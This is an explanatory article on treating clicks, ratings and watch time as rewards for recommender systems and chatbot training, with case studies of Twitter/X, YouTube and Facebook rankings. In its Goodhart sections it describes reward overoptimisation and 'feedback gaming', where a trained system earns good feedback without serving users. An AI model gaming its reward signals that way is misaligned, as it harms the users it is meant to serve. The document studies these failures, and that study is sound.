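# Noisy User Signals as Rewards for Recommender and Adaptive Systems

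## User signals, proxies and rewards

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees next. They belong to a wider class, adaptive systems, which change what they show, say or do in response to the person using them. These systems learn from user signals, which are recorded behaviours or bodily measures such as a click, a minute of watching, an emoji reaction or a pulse reading. Engineers infer implicit feedback from people's actions and collect explicit feedback by asking people for it, in a rating or a survey. They have used such signals as rewards, the numbers that training is meant to increase, in social media feeds, chatbots, tutoring programs and some experimental robots.

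A click is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something engineers want but cannot measure directly, such as whether a person found an article worth reading. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, attributes the proxy's weakness to the mix of mental processes behind behaviour. She argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered choices and easier to predict, so a system that optimises for predictable behaviour drifts towards them. Her position paper draws on earlier studies and includes no new experiment.

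An imperfect proxy can still be useful. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. For instance, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2020, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Ranking by predicted behaviour finds things that people choose to look at, but time spent doesn't show whether they are glad afterwards that they looked.

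### From a log to a ranked feed

Each time someone opens a feed, the platform logs what it showed, to whom, and what the person did next. Engineers train a model on these logs to predict a signal, such as how likely a given viewer is to like a given post. When they use the prediction as the reward, they call the model a reward model, or learned proxy. The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to show, say or do, and training adjusts it to raise the reward.

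In a feed the policy can be a short formula. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, describe how Instagram, which Meta owns, scores each candidate post c:

score(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

Each p is the predicted probability or amount of one action (a like, a comment, seconds of viewing), and each w is that action's weight. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 15. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.35. Another post with an 8% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.53 and ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it. The order therefore depends on the weights as well as the predictions. Meta tunes the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which tests settings on live users and uses the results to choose which to test next.

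The real formulas are more complicated. Instagram's also multiplies some groups of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Before a change reaches everyone, the platform runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the change.

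"Optimising for engagement" is an ambiguous phrase. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predicted clicks in the ranking formula from the measured clicks and impressions used to decide, usually after one or two weeks, whether to launch a change. Teams are judged on effects over six to twelve months, and the company tracks daily users and revenue. The measures at each level are proxies for those at the level above. There is no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise long-run retention, because the experiments would have to be many, large and slow, and in ordinary usage data the effect of a post is hard to separate from differences among the people who saw it.

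### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

A chatbot can compose a practically endless number of answers, so no log can hold a reaction to each. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the basic method for language models. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

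The fitting step commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two answers with equal scores r each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Signals from ordinary users can replace the paid raters' choices. Lambert gives the examples of regenerating an answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message, and warns that a more specific reward also gives the optimiser more to exploit.

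A reward can be used without changing the language model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, separately covers methods that use the reward only to choose among the model's outputs. The simplest is best-of-n, which generates n answers, scores them all and delivers the one with the highest score. A feed that picks the highest-scoring post from a few hundred candidates does much the same thing, so best-of-n is useful for studying the effects of a flawed proxy.

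### What error does to learning

Some error in user signals is random noise, as when a thumb slips or someone abandons a good video because the bus has arrived. These errors raise the signal about as often as they lower it, so averaging reduces them. The mean of four independent readings has a quarter of the error variance of one. Noise makes learning slower and increases the amount of data needed, but enough data will usually average it out.

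More data does not reduce systematic error, which skews a signal in the same direction for some content, situations or users. If a sensational headline consistently draws clicks that people regret, a million more clicks only give the model a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Deployment can make the error worse because the ranking shapes the behaviour that becomes the next round of training data. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs that got ahead early came to dominate, but they were different songs in identical runs, and the songs' quality, measured without the ranking, predicted their popularity poorly.

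People also differ in how readily they give feedback. Some react to almost everything and others to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues found that on Instagram the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past like rate, so a good part of the prediction describes the viewer rather than the post. For people who like posts often, likes therefore carry more weight relative to the other terms in the formula. A model can adjust for this when it has a long history of each person, but it has no such history for newcomers.

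### Best-of-n, with noise and then with bait

Suppose each candidate has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + e, where e is random error. V and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a candidate picked at random, U and V both average 0. The candidate with the highest U among 10 has an average U of about 2.18 and an average V of about 1.09. With 100 candidates, these averages rise to about 3.55 and 1.77.

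The top candidate's expected true value is half its proxy score because candidates reach the top partly by being good and partly by being lucky, and here the two have equal variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule: if V and e are independent normal variables with mean zero, a candidate's expected V is its U multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)). This noise halves the apparent gain but doesn't reverse it, since a higher U still means a higher expected V. The loss relative to perfect selection is smaller than half. Selecting on V itself would yield 2.51 from 100 candidates, so the noisy proxy captures about 71% of that, and averaging four readings per candidate would raise V from 1.77 to about 2.24.

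Suppose 2% of candidates carry bait, a feature that raises U and lowers V, such as a headline that describes something the article doesn't contain. Stronger selection encounters this flaw more often, because the chance that a pool of n candidates contains at least one bait item is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for 10 candidates and 87% for 100. To calculate averages, suppose also that each bait item has V = −2 and U = 6, which is high enough to beat ordinary candidates almost every time.

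| Candidates | Chance of bait in the pool | U, noise only | V, noise only | U, with bait | V, with bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.88 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 40% | 2.78 | 1.39 | 4.06 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 87% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.67 | −1.50 |

With bait included, the proxy score in the table keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. True value peaks at about 0.57 with six or seven candidates, falls to almost zero by 25, and at 100 is far worse than a random pick. Anyone who tested this system with 10 candidates would have correctly concluded that the proxy was useful at that selection strength.

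The noise-only columns depend on noise that is equally large for every candidate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a proxy that reads very good and very bad candidates exactly but adds zero-average noise, with variance 4, to middling ones whose V lies between −1 and 1. The top scores then go almost entirely to middling candidates that got lucky, and V stops growing however hard one selects. (They put the limit of V at 0. Working through the normal tails gives 1, which is still a ceiling.)

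### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Economists encountered this problem before engineers did. Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

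Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart is selection on an imperfect correlate of the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. The noise-only columns of the table show the same effect. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range where the proxy and goal were correlated. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may score length itself, and the policy will keep adding words long after they stop helping. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and goal share a cause, so raising the proxy does not change the goal. Adversarial Goodhart involves active manipulation of the proxy, including feedback gaming, where a trained system gets good feedback from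 users without serving them.

Overoptimisation means training so hard on a proxy that the proxy keeps rising while the thing wanted stalls or falls. Human judgements cost too much to trace that curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues put a large reward model in the place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, the researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and they then optimised a language model against each proxy while watching the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

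R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the original's. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 for 10 candidates and 3.62 for 100. The constant α is the initial rate of gain and β the rate at which the curve bends down, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and it held when they went on to 60,000, which is a more demanding test than fitting a curve afterwards. Independent normal noise could not have produced the fall. They attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, and found that larger proxy models suffered less of it.

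Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) clarify the effect of label noise in the same kind of experiment. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. Taken at face value, that means 500 times the data yields about 40% more improvement. They then drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that 33.6% of them disagreed with the gold model. The same growth law still fitted well, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.96, against 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels. This is good evidence for learning from noisy feedback, provided the noise resembles theirs, in which close calls flipped most often and no type of answer gained from the flips. Noise in clicks can't be assumed to have these properties. Also, the "human" feedback in both experiments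 came from another model.

### The KL penalty and heavy tails

If trouble comes from going too far, one remedy is to charge for distance. Developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average U − β × KL(new policy, original policy)

and the policy stays near its starting point unless the reward pays for the move. (This β sets the price of distance and has nothing to do with the β in the gold-score curve.) Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular such control in 2026. In Gao and colleagues' runs it acted much like stopping early: the policy travelled less far, but for a given distance its gold score was no better. They add that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

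How much protection the penalty gives depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. Normal errors have light tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so one extreme reading can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and delivering no more value than it did. A policy can add 5 to the average reward by producing outputs with reward t about 5/t of the time. Under heavy tails, the resulting divergence from the original policy approaches zero as t grows, so the penalty on such a policy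 becomes negligible.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a related, more pessimistic result. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers on the proxy.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for heavy tails and found that scores mostly looked normal, with one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13, more than picking the best of 60,000 answers would produce, and would gain only a few hundredths of a point. Yet light tails and independence together should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails because the features that earn undeserved reward also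 make answers worse. The bait in the table works the same way, without a heavy tail.

A predicted probability of a like cannot exceed 1, so it has no extreme tail, whereas raw seconds watched or share counts may. Capping the reward removes extreme values, but when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, it also hides real differences between large outcomes. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the cap.

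### Testing on new people

Engineers normally test a predictive model on data they kept out of training, and the easiest way to set data aside is to split the log at random, row by row. With user signals, this puts rows from most active users in both the training and test sets, so a model can do well in the test by recognising users it was trained on.

Suppose half the users like 40% of the posts they see, the other half like 2%, and a model predicts likes from each user's rate alone, with no information about the posts. Given one liked and one unliked viewing drawn at random from the test set, the model will score the liked one higher 79% of the time, counting ties as half. That looks respectable, but the figure is 50% for users who weren't in the training data, because the model has no like rates for them.

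A held-out-user test avoids this problem by splitting the data by user instead of by row. The model trains without any data from, say, one user in five and is then tested on those users. The drop in accuracy between the two tests shows how much the model relied on data from the individual and how well the signal's meaning carries over to new users. If a real newcomer would first go through a short calibration, the test should give the model only that much data from each held-out user. An average over held-out users can also hide a group for whom the model fails. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that a single model of survey answers performed differently for different users and kinds of content.

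A model that passes a test on held-out users may still predict the wrong thing. Lambert separates overfitting, where a model does worse on new data for the same task, from overoptimisation, where it does better at a task that was never quite the right one. Testing on held-out users reveals overfitting to particular people, but it doesn't reveal that a model favours clickbait, because misleading headlines draw clicks from held-out users too.

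An A/B test gives more direct evidence because it measures how the whole policy affects live users, but the result depends on the outcome chosen and how long the test runs. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula, such as the one against clickbait. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active.

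## Feed ranking by predicted engagement on Twitter and X

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, is easier for outsiders to study than most social networks. The company has twice published code for its ranking algorithm. Users can also switch from the ranked feed, now called For You, to Following, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Researchers can collect both feeds for the same person and see what the ranking changes.

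### How a post gets its score

The company first published its code in 2023. The April version that year predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). *Essays on Economics of Media*, a doctoral dissertation (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025), notes that Twitter ranked posts by a weighted average of such measures. Instagram's ranking takes much the same form. A reply counts the same whether it thanks the author or insults them, so the weight on replies determines how high a post can rank when few people like it and many want to argue with it.

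X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in 2023 to keep the published code up to date, but X never updated it, according to Social Media Today, a trade news site. In January 2026 the company published a new version. A component called Thunder supplies posts from followed accounts, and another called Phoenix looks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow that resemble the last 128 posts the user engaged with. The system still ranks by predicted likes, replies, reposts and viewing time, but gives viewing time more weight than before. Mutes and blocks lower an author's reach. X also limits how many posts by one author a follower sees in a day.

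The main change is the source of the predictions. Musk said AI models had run the feed entirely since the previous November, whereas earlier versions relied on more complicated hand-written code. A window of 128 posts ties the feed closely to recent behaviour. If someone sees 25 posts a day and engages with a quarter of them, the window covers about three weeks, and 13 replies in one bad-tempered evening fill a tenth of it.

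### An audit against the chronological feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site and had them install a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed, using an overlay to keep participants from reading them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered the same questions about every tweet, with both sets mixed in random order. The team had preregistered its hypotheses and analysis, and the journal *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025.

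The chronological baseline matters because users choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in both feeds, so only the difference between the feeds can be attributed to the ranking.

Results are in standard deviations (SD) of the same measure in the chronological feed. Ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the author's political opponents (0.24 SD). Reading them left people angrier (0.27 SD) and with a lower opinion of the political side they oppose (0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The difference looks smaller as a share of tweets: 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

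Participants judged the anger and hostility themselves, and partisans may read more anger into an opponent's tweet than the author expressed. The language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets using only their text, without images or links, and produced similar results. GPT-4 has its own biases, but it is unlikely to have all of the participants' biases.

Ranked tweets left people feeling slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had hypothesized that people would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test how their rankings affect retention, and pleasant feeds should bring people back.

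For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, ranked tweets scored slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 SD, so predicted engagement captured something that people value. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site, but there was little sign in the ratings that it also shows them much more of what they say they want.

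The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users: 53% were under 35, against 33% in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, against 43%. The ratings also capture reactions to one tweet at a time, which may not last. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over up to three months. The chronological baseline also contains some of the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them, and users may have learnt to write tweets that it promotes. The audit would therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

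### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by users' answers. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see more like it. For each person, the new feed contained the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets, with ties broken at random.

This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Twitter's ranking had raised that side's share of political tweets from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving participants what they in effect asked for is a success for a platform that only wants to satisfy its users, but it is a poor way to reduce political hostility.

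Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets tied, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The feed then contained much less hostile content, and tweets from the reader's own side made up no larger a share than in the other feeds.

It is hard to say how a real feed of this kind would perform. The simulation used people's actual answers, which a platform rarely has and would need to predict. Twitter has experimented with its "see less often" button as a rare but explicit answer. The simulation also chose from only about twenty tweets, roughly half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

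### Replying to posts one dislikes

The 2023 audit compared whole feeds and did not identify which signal caused the anger. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied how people respond to posts that clash with their values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with national quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship. A browser extension collected each person's For You and Following feeds. Participants also answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and the researchers compared the answers with the values in the posts.

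Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with those values. Participants mostly liked and reposted things that agreed with them, and the mismatch was in their replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein told 404 Media that there seemed to be "some evidence" that the algorithm learned more from them. If so, people who reply to infuriating posts will see more of them, which gives them more to reply to.

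*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that a post is more likely to draw engagement from people who disagree with it than from people who agree. That claim is too broad if most interactions were likes and reposts of agreeable posts. If people engaged mainly with posts they dislike, engagement would be a bad signal altogether, whereas a problem confined to replies might require only a different weight for them in the ranking.

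The study was observational. The researchers did not change anyone's feed, so they could not show that a user's angry replies caused the next infuriating post to appear. Posts that provoke everybody may also spread because they are popular, whatever a particular user does. The timing also matters, because the data come from the last weeks before a presidential election, when X presumably had more provocative political posts than usual.

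The pattern appeared across the political spectrum but was stronger among Democrats. Epstein gave 404 Media two possible reasons but declined to choose between them. X may carry more right-wing content, in which case Democrats would see more posts that clash with their values however they behaved. Or Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. One way to find out would be to compare Democrats and Republicans who reply to opposing posts at the same rate. The gap between them should remain if the supply of content causes it and disappear if replying habits do.

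### Changes at X in 2026

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". But he agreed with its central point, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He added that in July X had given the reply predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

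If the boost multiplies the reply term, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply now gets as much credit on that term as a stranger's post with a 15% chance. A stranger's provocation with a 5% chance of a reply used to score five times as high as the friend's post on this term, and now scores a third as high. The provocation's own score has not changed, so it may still rank first for someone who has few friends on X. The boost would also apply to a quarrel with a friend.

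Bier's admission that replies drove the problem is stronger evidence for the causal step than the study could offer, because X can experiment on its own feed. His claim about the size of the improvement has less support. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports an independent measurement or a definition of ragebait to check the figure against. Engadget's reporter wrote that his own feed suggested otherwise, but that is one person's impression. The article also notes that X had not formally responded to the study. Repeating the 2024 data collection after the July change would test the claimed improvement.

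In October 2026 Musk announced a further change. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, X has developed a ranking model that predicts viewing time more accurately and a retrieval model that finds posts people are likely to read to the end. Retrieval picks the candidate posts for a feed, and ranking orders them. Musk did not say how far the rollout had gone or how much weight the new predictions would have relative to likes and replies. He also posted a chart and claimed that users' active time was growing exponentially, but nobody outside X has verified this.

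Ranking by reading time rewards posts that people read without responding, so a careful explanation may do better than it would under a count of replies. But a person can read a long quarrel to the end and regret it. Reading time is also one of the more passive signals, which critics of engagement ranking worry about most because people give them with the least thought.

### When time spent rises and welfare falls

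Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this worry mathematically. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users better off but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

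In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and welfare means benefit to the reflective self. Each post in the user's feed is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self stays interested in the feed with probability q. Its interest lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each of these posts brings an average net benefit of v − W.

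The user may not leave at that point. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and if it does, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The chance of one unwanted post is p, of a second p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) unwanted posts on average. Each costs W and brings nothing. Over the whole session,

expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

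expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative.

With q = 0.8 and W = 1, the reflective self wants five posts on average. In the third column of the table below, the value of a post stays at 2 as the platform moves towards more moreish content. In the last column, more moreish posts are also more valuable, with v = 2 + p.

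| Moreishness p | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit, v = 2 | Net benefit, v = 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 (the user stays away) | 0.5 |

With v fixed at 2, raising p from 0 to 0.8 nearly doubles the time spent and cuts the benefit by four-fifths. A platform that tested each increase would see engagement rise every time until p passed 0.83. Just above that point, the benefit turns negative and the user quits altogether, much like people who use a platform heavily and then delete their accounts.

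Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If the platform keeps p at 0 and raises q from 0.8 to 0.875, because it has found posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, the user again views eight posts and the benefit rises to 8. At p = 0.75 the session is just as long but the benefit is 2, so session length can't distinguish the two cases. The last column of the table mixes them, with benefit and time rising together only until p is about 0.55.

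Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the content that serves the user best, the engaging content must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per post, or both. Their example of the second case is a search for how to pair a set of earphones, where one good video would answer the question but five poor ones keep the person watching. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. Under this model, a platform needs to know which kind of content it has before it can tell whether engagement ranking serves its users well.

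The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the real ones, though some people would say that an evening of silly videos can be worthwhile without the reflective self's approval. It also assumes that users foresee how much time they will lose and take this into account when deciding whether to open the app. Users who underestimate the lost time would keep coming back even though the app leaves them worse off. The platform learns of the problem when people quit, and these users would quit late or never.

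The 2023 audit broadly fits the model. Twitter's ranking raised time spent, and the political tweets it chose were angrier and less wanted than the newest ones. Overall, though, people wanted the tweets it chose slightly more than the newest ones, which looks more like the left-hand part of the mixed case. The audit was based on ratings, so it doesn't show how removing the angry posts would change the time people spend.

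### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran an experiment that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The recruitment materials didn't mention toxicity. The extension only recorded what people did for the first two weeks, then also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen treatment group for the next six. A machine-learning classifier estimated the share of people who would call a text toxic, roughly meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. It removed 6.6% of the posts and comments on the three sites, usually within half a second, and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

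Beknazar-Yuzbashev's dissertation on the experiment reports that time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and time on YouTube fell by 6.8%. Time on Twitter fell by only about 0.4 minutes from an average of 24, which is not statistically significant, even though the extension hid a larger share of posts there than on Facebook. The margin of error includes both a fall of nearly a tenth, as on Facebook, and a rise of several per cent. People did open Twitter less often, and they clicked through to comments 13% less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about Facebook than about Twitter, the platform that the two audits examined.

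The treatment group's own writing also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This suggests that hostile posts lead to more hostile posts, an effect missing from a model with a single user and a fixed supply of content.

If toxic posts are moreish in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, hiding them should shorten sessions and leave people better off. The fall in time on Facebook fits the prediction of shorter sessions, but time would also have fallen if the extension had removed posts that people enjoyed. People spent 1.8 minutes a day more on a set of 38 other sites, nearly all of it on other social media such as Reddit. That increase is about four-fifths of the combined fall on the three treated sites, though all of these estimates are rough. It doesn't show whether people were better off, because they may have found a better use for the time or gone looking for what the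 extension had taken away.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev tried to measure welfare directly in two ways. In a survey at the end of the experiment, the treatment group showed no significant difference in well-being or in how much they valued keeping the extension for another month. Only about half of the participants answered, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

The other attempt was a separate online experiment with 4,120 Americans, who copied out social media posts as practice for a longer paid task. Some saw a post expressing hatred of a racial group, and others saw the same post expressing hatred of Mondays. Two other groups saw an insult, one with a swear word and one without. Participants could click to read the comments, which earned them nothing. They then named the pay they would want for copying out 100 posts. The lowest bidder would get the job at the second-lowest bid, so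 participants had no reason to overstate or understate their price.

The hateful post raised clicks on the comments by 9.4 percentage points, from a base of about a third, and raised the pay people asked for by $0.62, from an average of about $13. People looked further into something they wanted more money to keep reading, which is the pattern of moreish content, though the evidence on pay is only suggestive (p = 0.038). Swearing had no detectable effect on pay, and people found the profane post more entertaining than the polite version. The classifier in the field experiment would have hidden both the hateful post and the profane one, so the time Facebook lost may have included time people enjoyed as well as time they were glad to be rid of.

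## How publishers respond when engagement is rewarded

A ranking also affects what people make. Publishers and creators can see how each post does, and many repeat whatever did well. An A/B test on users will largely miss this effect, because both test groups see posts from the same pool and creators respond to the platform as a whole. YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018 changed what their rankings rewarded, and both companies heard from creators soon afterwards.

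### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team, under the engineer Cristos Goodrow, set its algorithm to maximise clicks. Views surged, but Business Insider reports that people often hopped from video to video instead of finishing them. Viewers decide whether to click from the title and thumbnail, so creators worked on those, and some produced clickbait, meaning titles or pictures that attract clicks the content doesn't deserve. Goodrow told WNYC Studios about a video whose thumbnail showed a boxer being knocked out, but which contained only someone talking about the fight. Creators known as "Reply Girls" showed cleavage in their thumbnails and copied the tags of popular videos so that their own would appear alongside.

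YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), a notice to creators that March, announced that time watched would now count for more than clicks. YouTube made the same change to search ranking in October. A video that people abandon after four seconds gets a click but hardly any viewing time. According to Goodrow's later account for YouTube, views dropped by 20% at once while total viewing time rose, so a team judged on views would have cancelled the change.

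Creators adapted within months. Some shortened their videos so that more people would finish them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes of watch time. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood the system, which credited a video with the length of the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. That reward has the weakness Kleinberg and colleagues identified, because sessions get longer when videos are hard to stop watching as well as when they are good. Critics inside and outside the company told Fortune (2019) that watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

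YouTube's next proxy, "valued watchtime", came from surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. Engineers test the model on answers kept out of training. Goodrow describes holding back individual answers rather than all of a user's answers, so the test may not show how well the model predicts for people who ignore surveys. He also writes that the system gives less weight to shares from someone who shares everything, which corrects for differences in how readily people give feedback.

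Satisfaction is also an imperfect goal, because a viewer may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also uses human evaluators' judgements of reliability. This need not reduce engagement. YouTube reports that when it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The Mozilla Foundation disputes the company's claim that it puts satisfaction first.

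### Facebook's score for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor posts likely to start conversations. Mosseri (2018), announcing the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*, warned publishers to expect less reach and said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall.

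Citing internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

The new measure was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments to estimate how much extra likes or comments would increase posting. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society objected that the documents mention no questions about what the posts or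 comments contained.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, roughly five words. Interactions between members of the same group were multiplied by 0.5, and those between strangers by 0.3. If likes between friends count in full, a holiday photo with 100 likes from friends earns 100 points, while a news post that 20 strangers like and 30 more argue about in long comments earns 276. The news post scores higher because the premium for comments is much larger than the discount for strangers.

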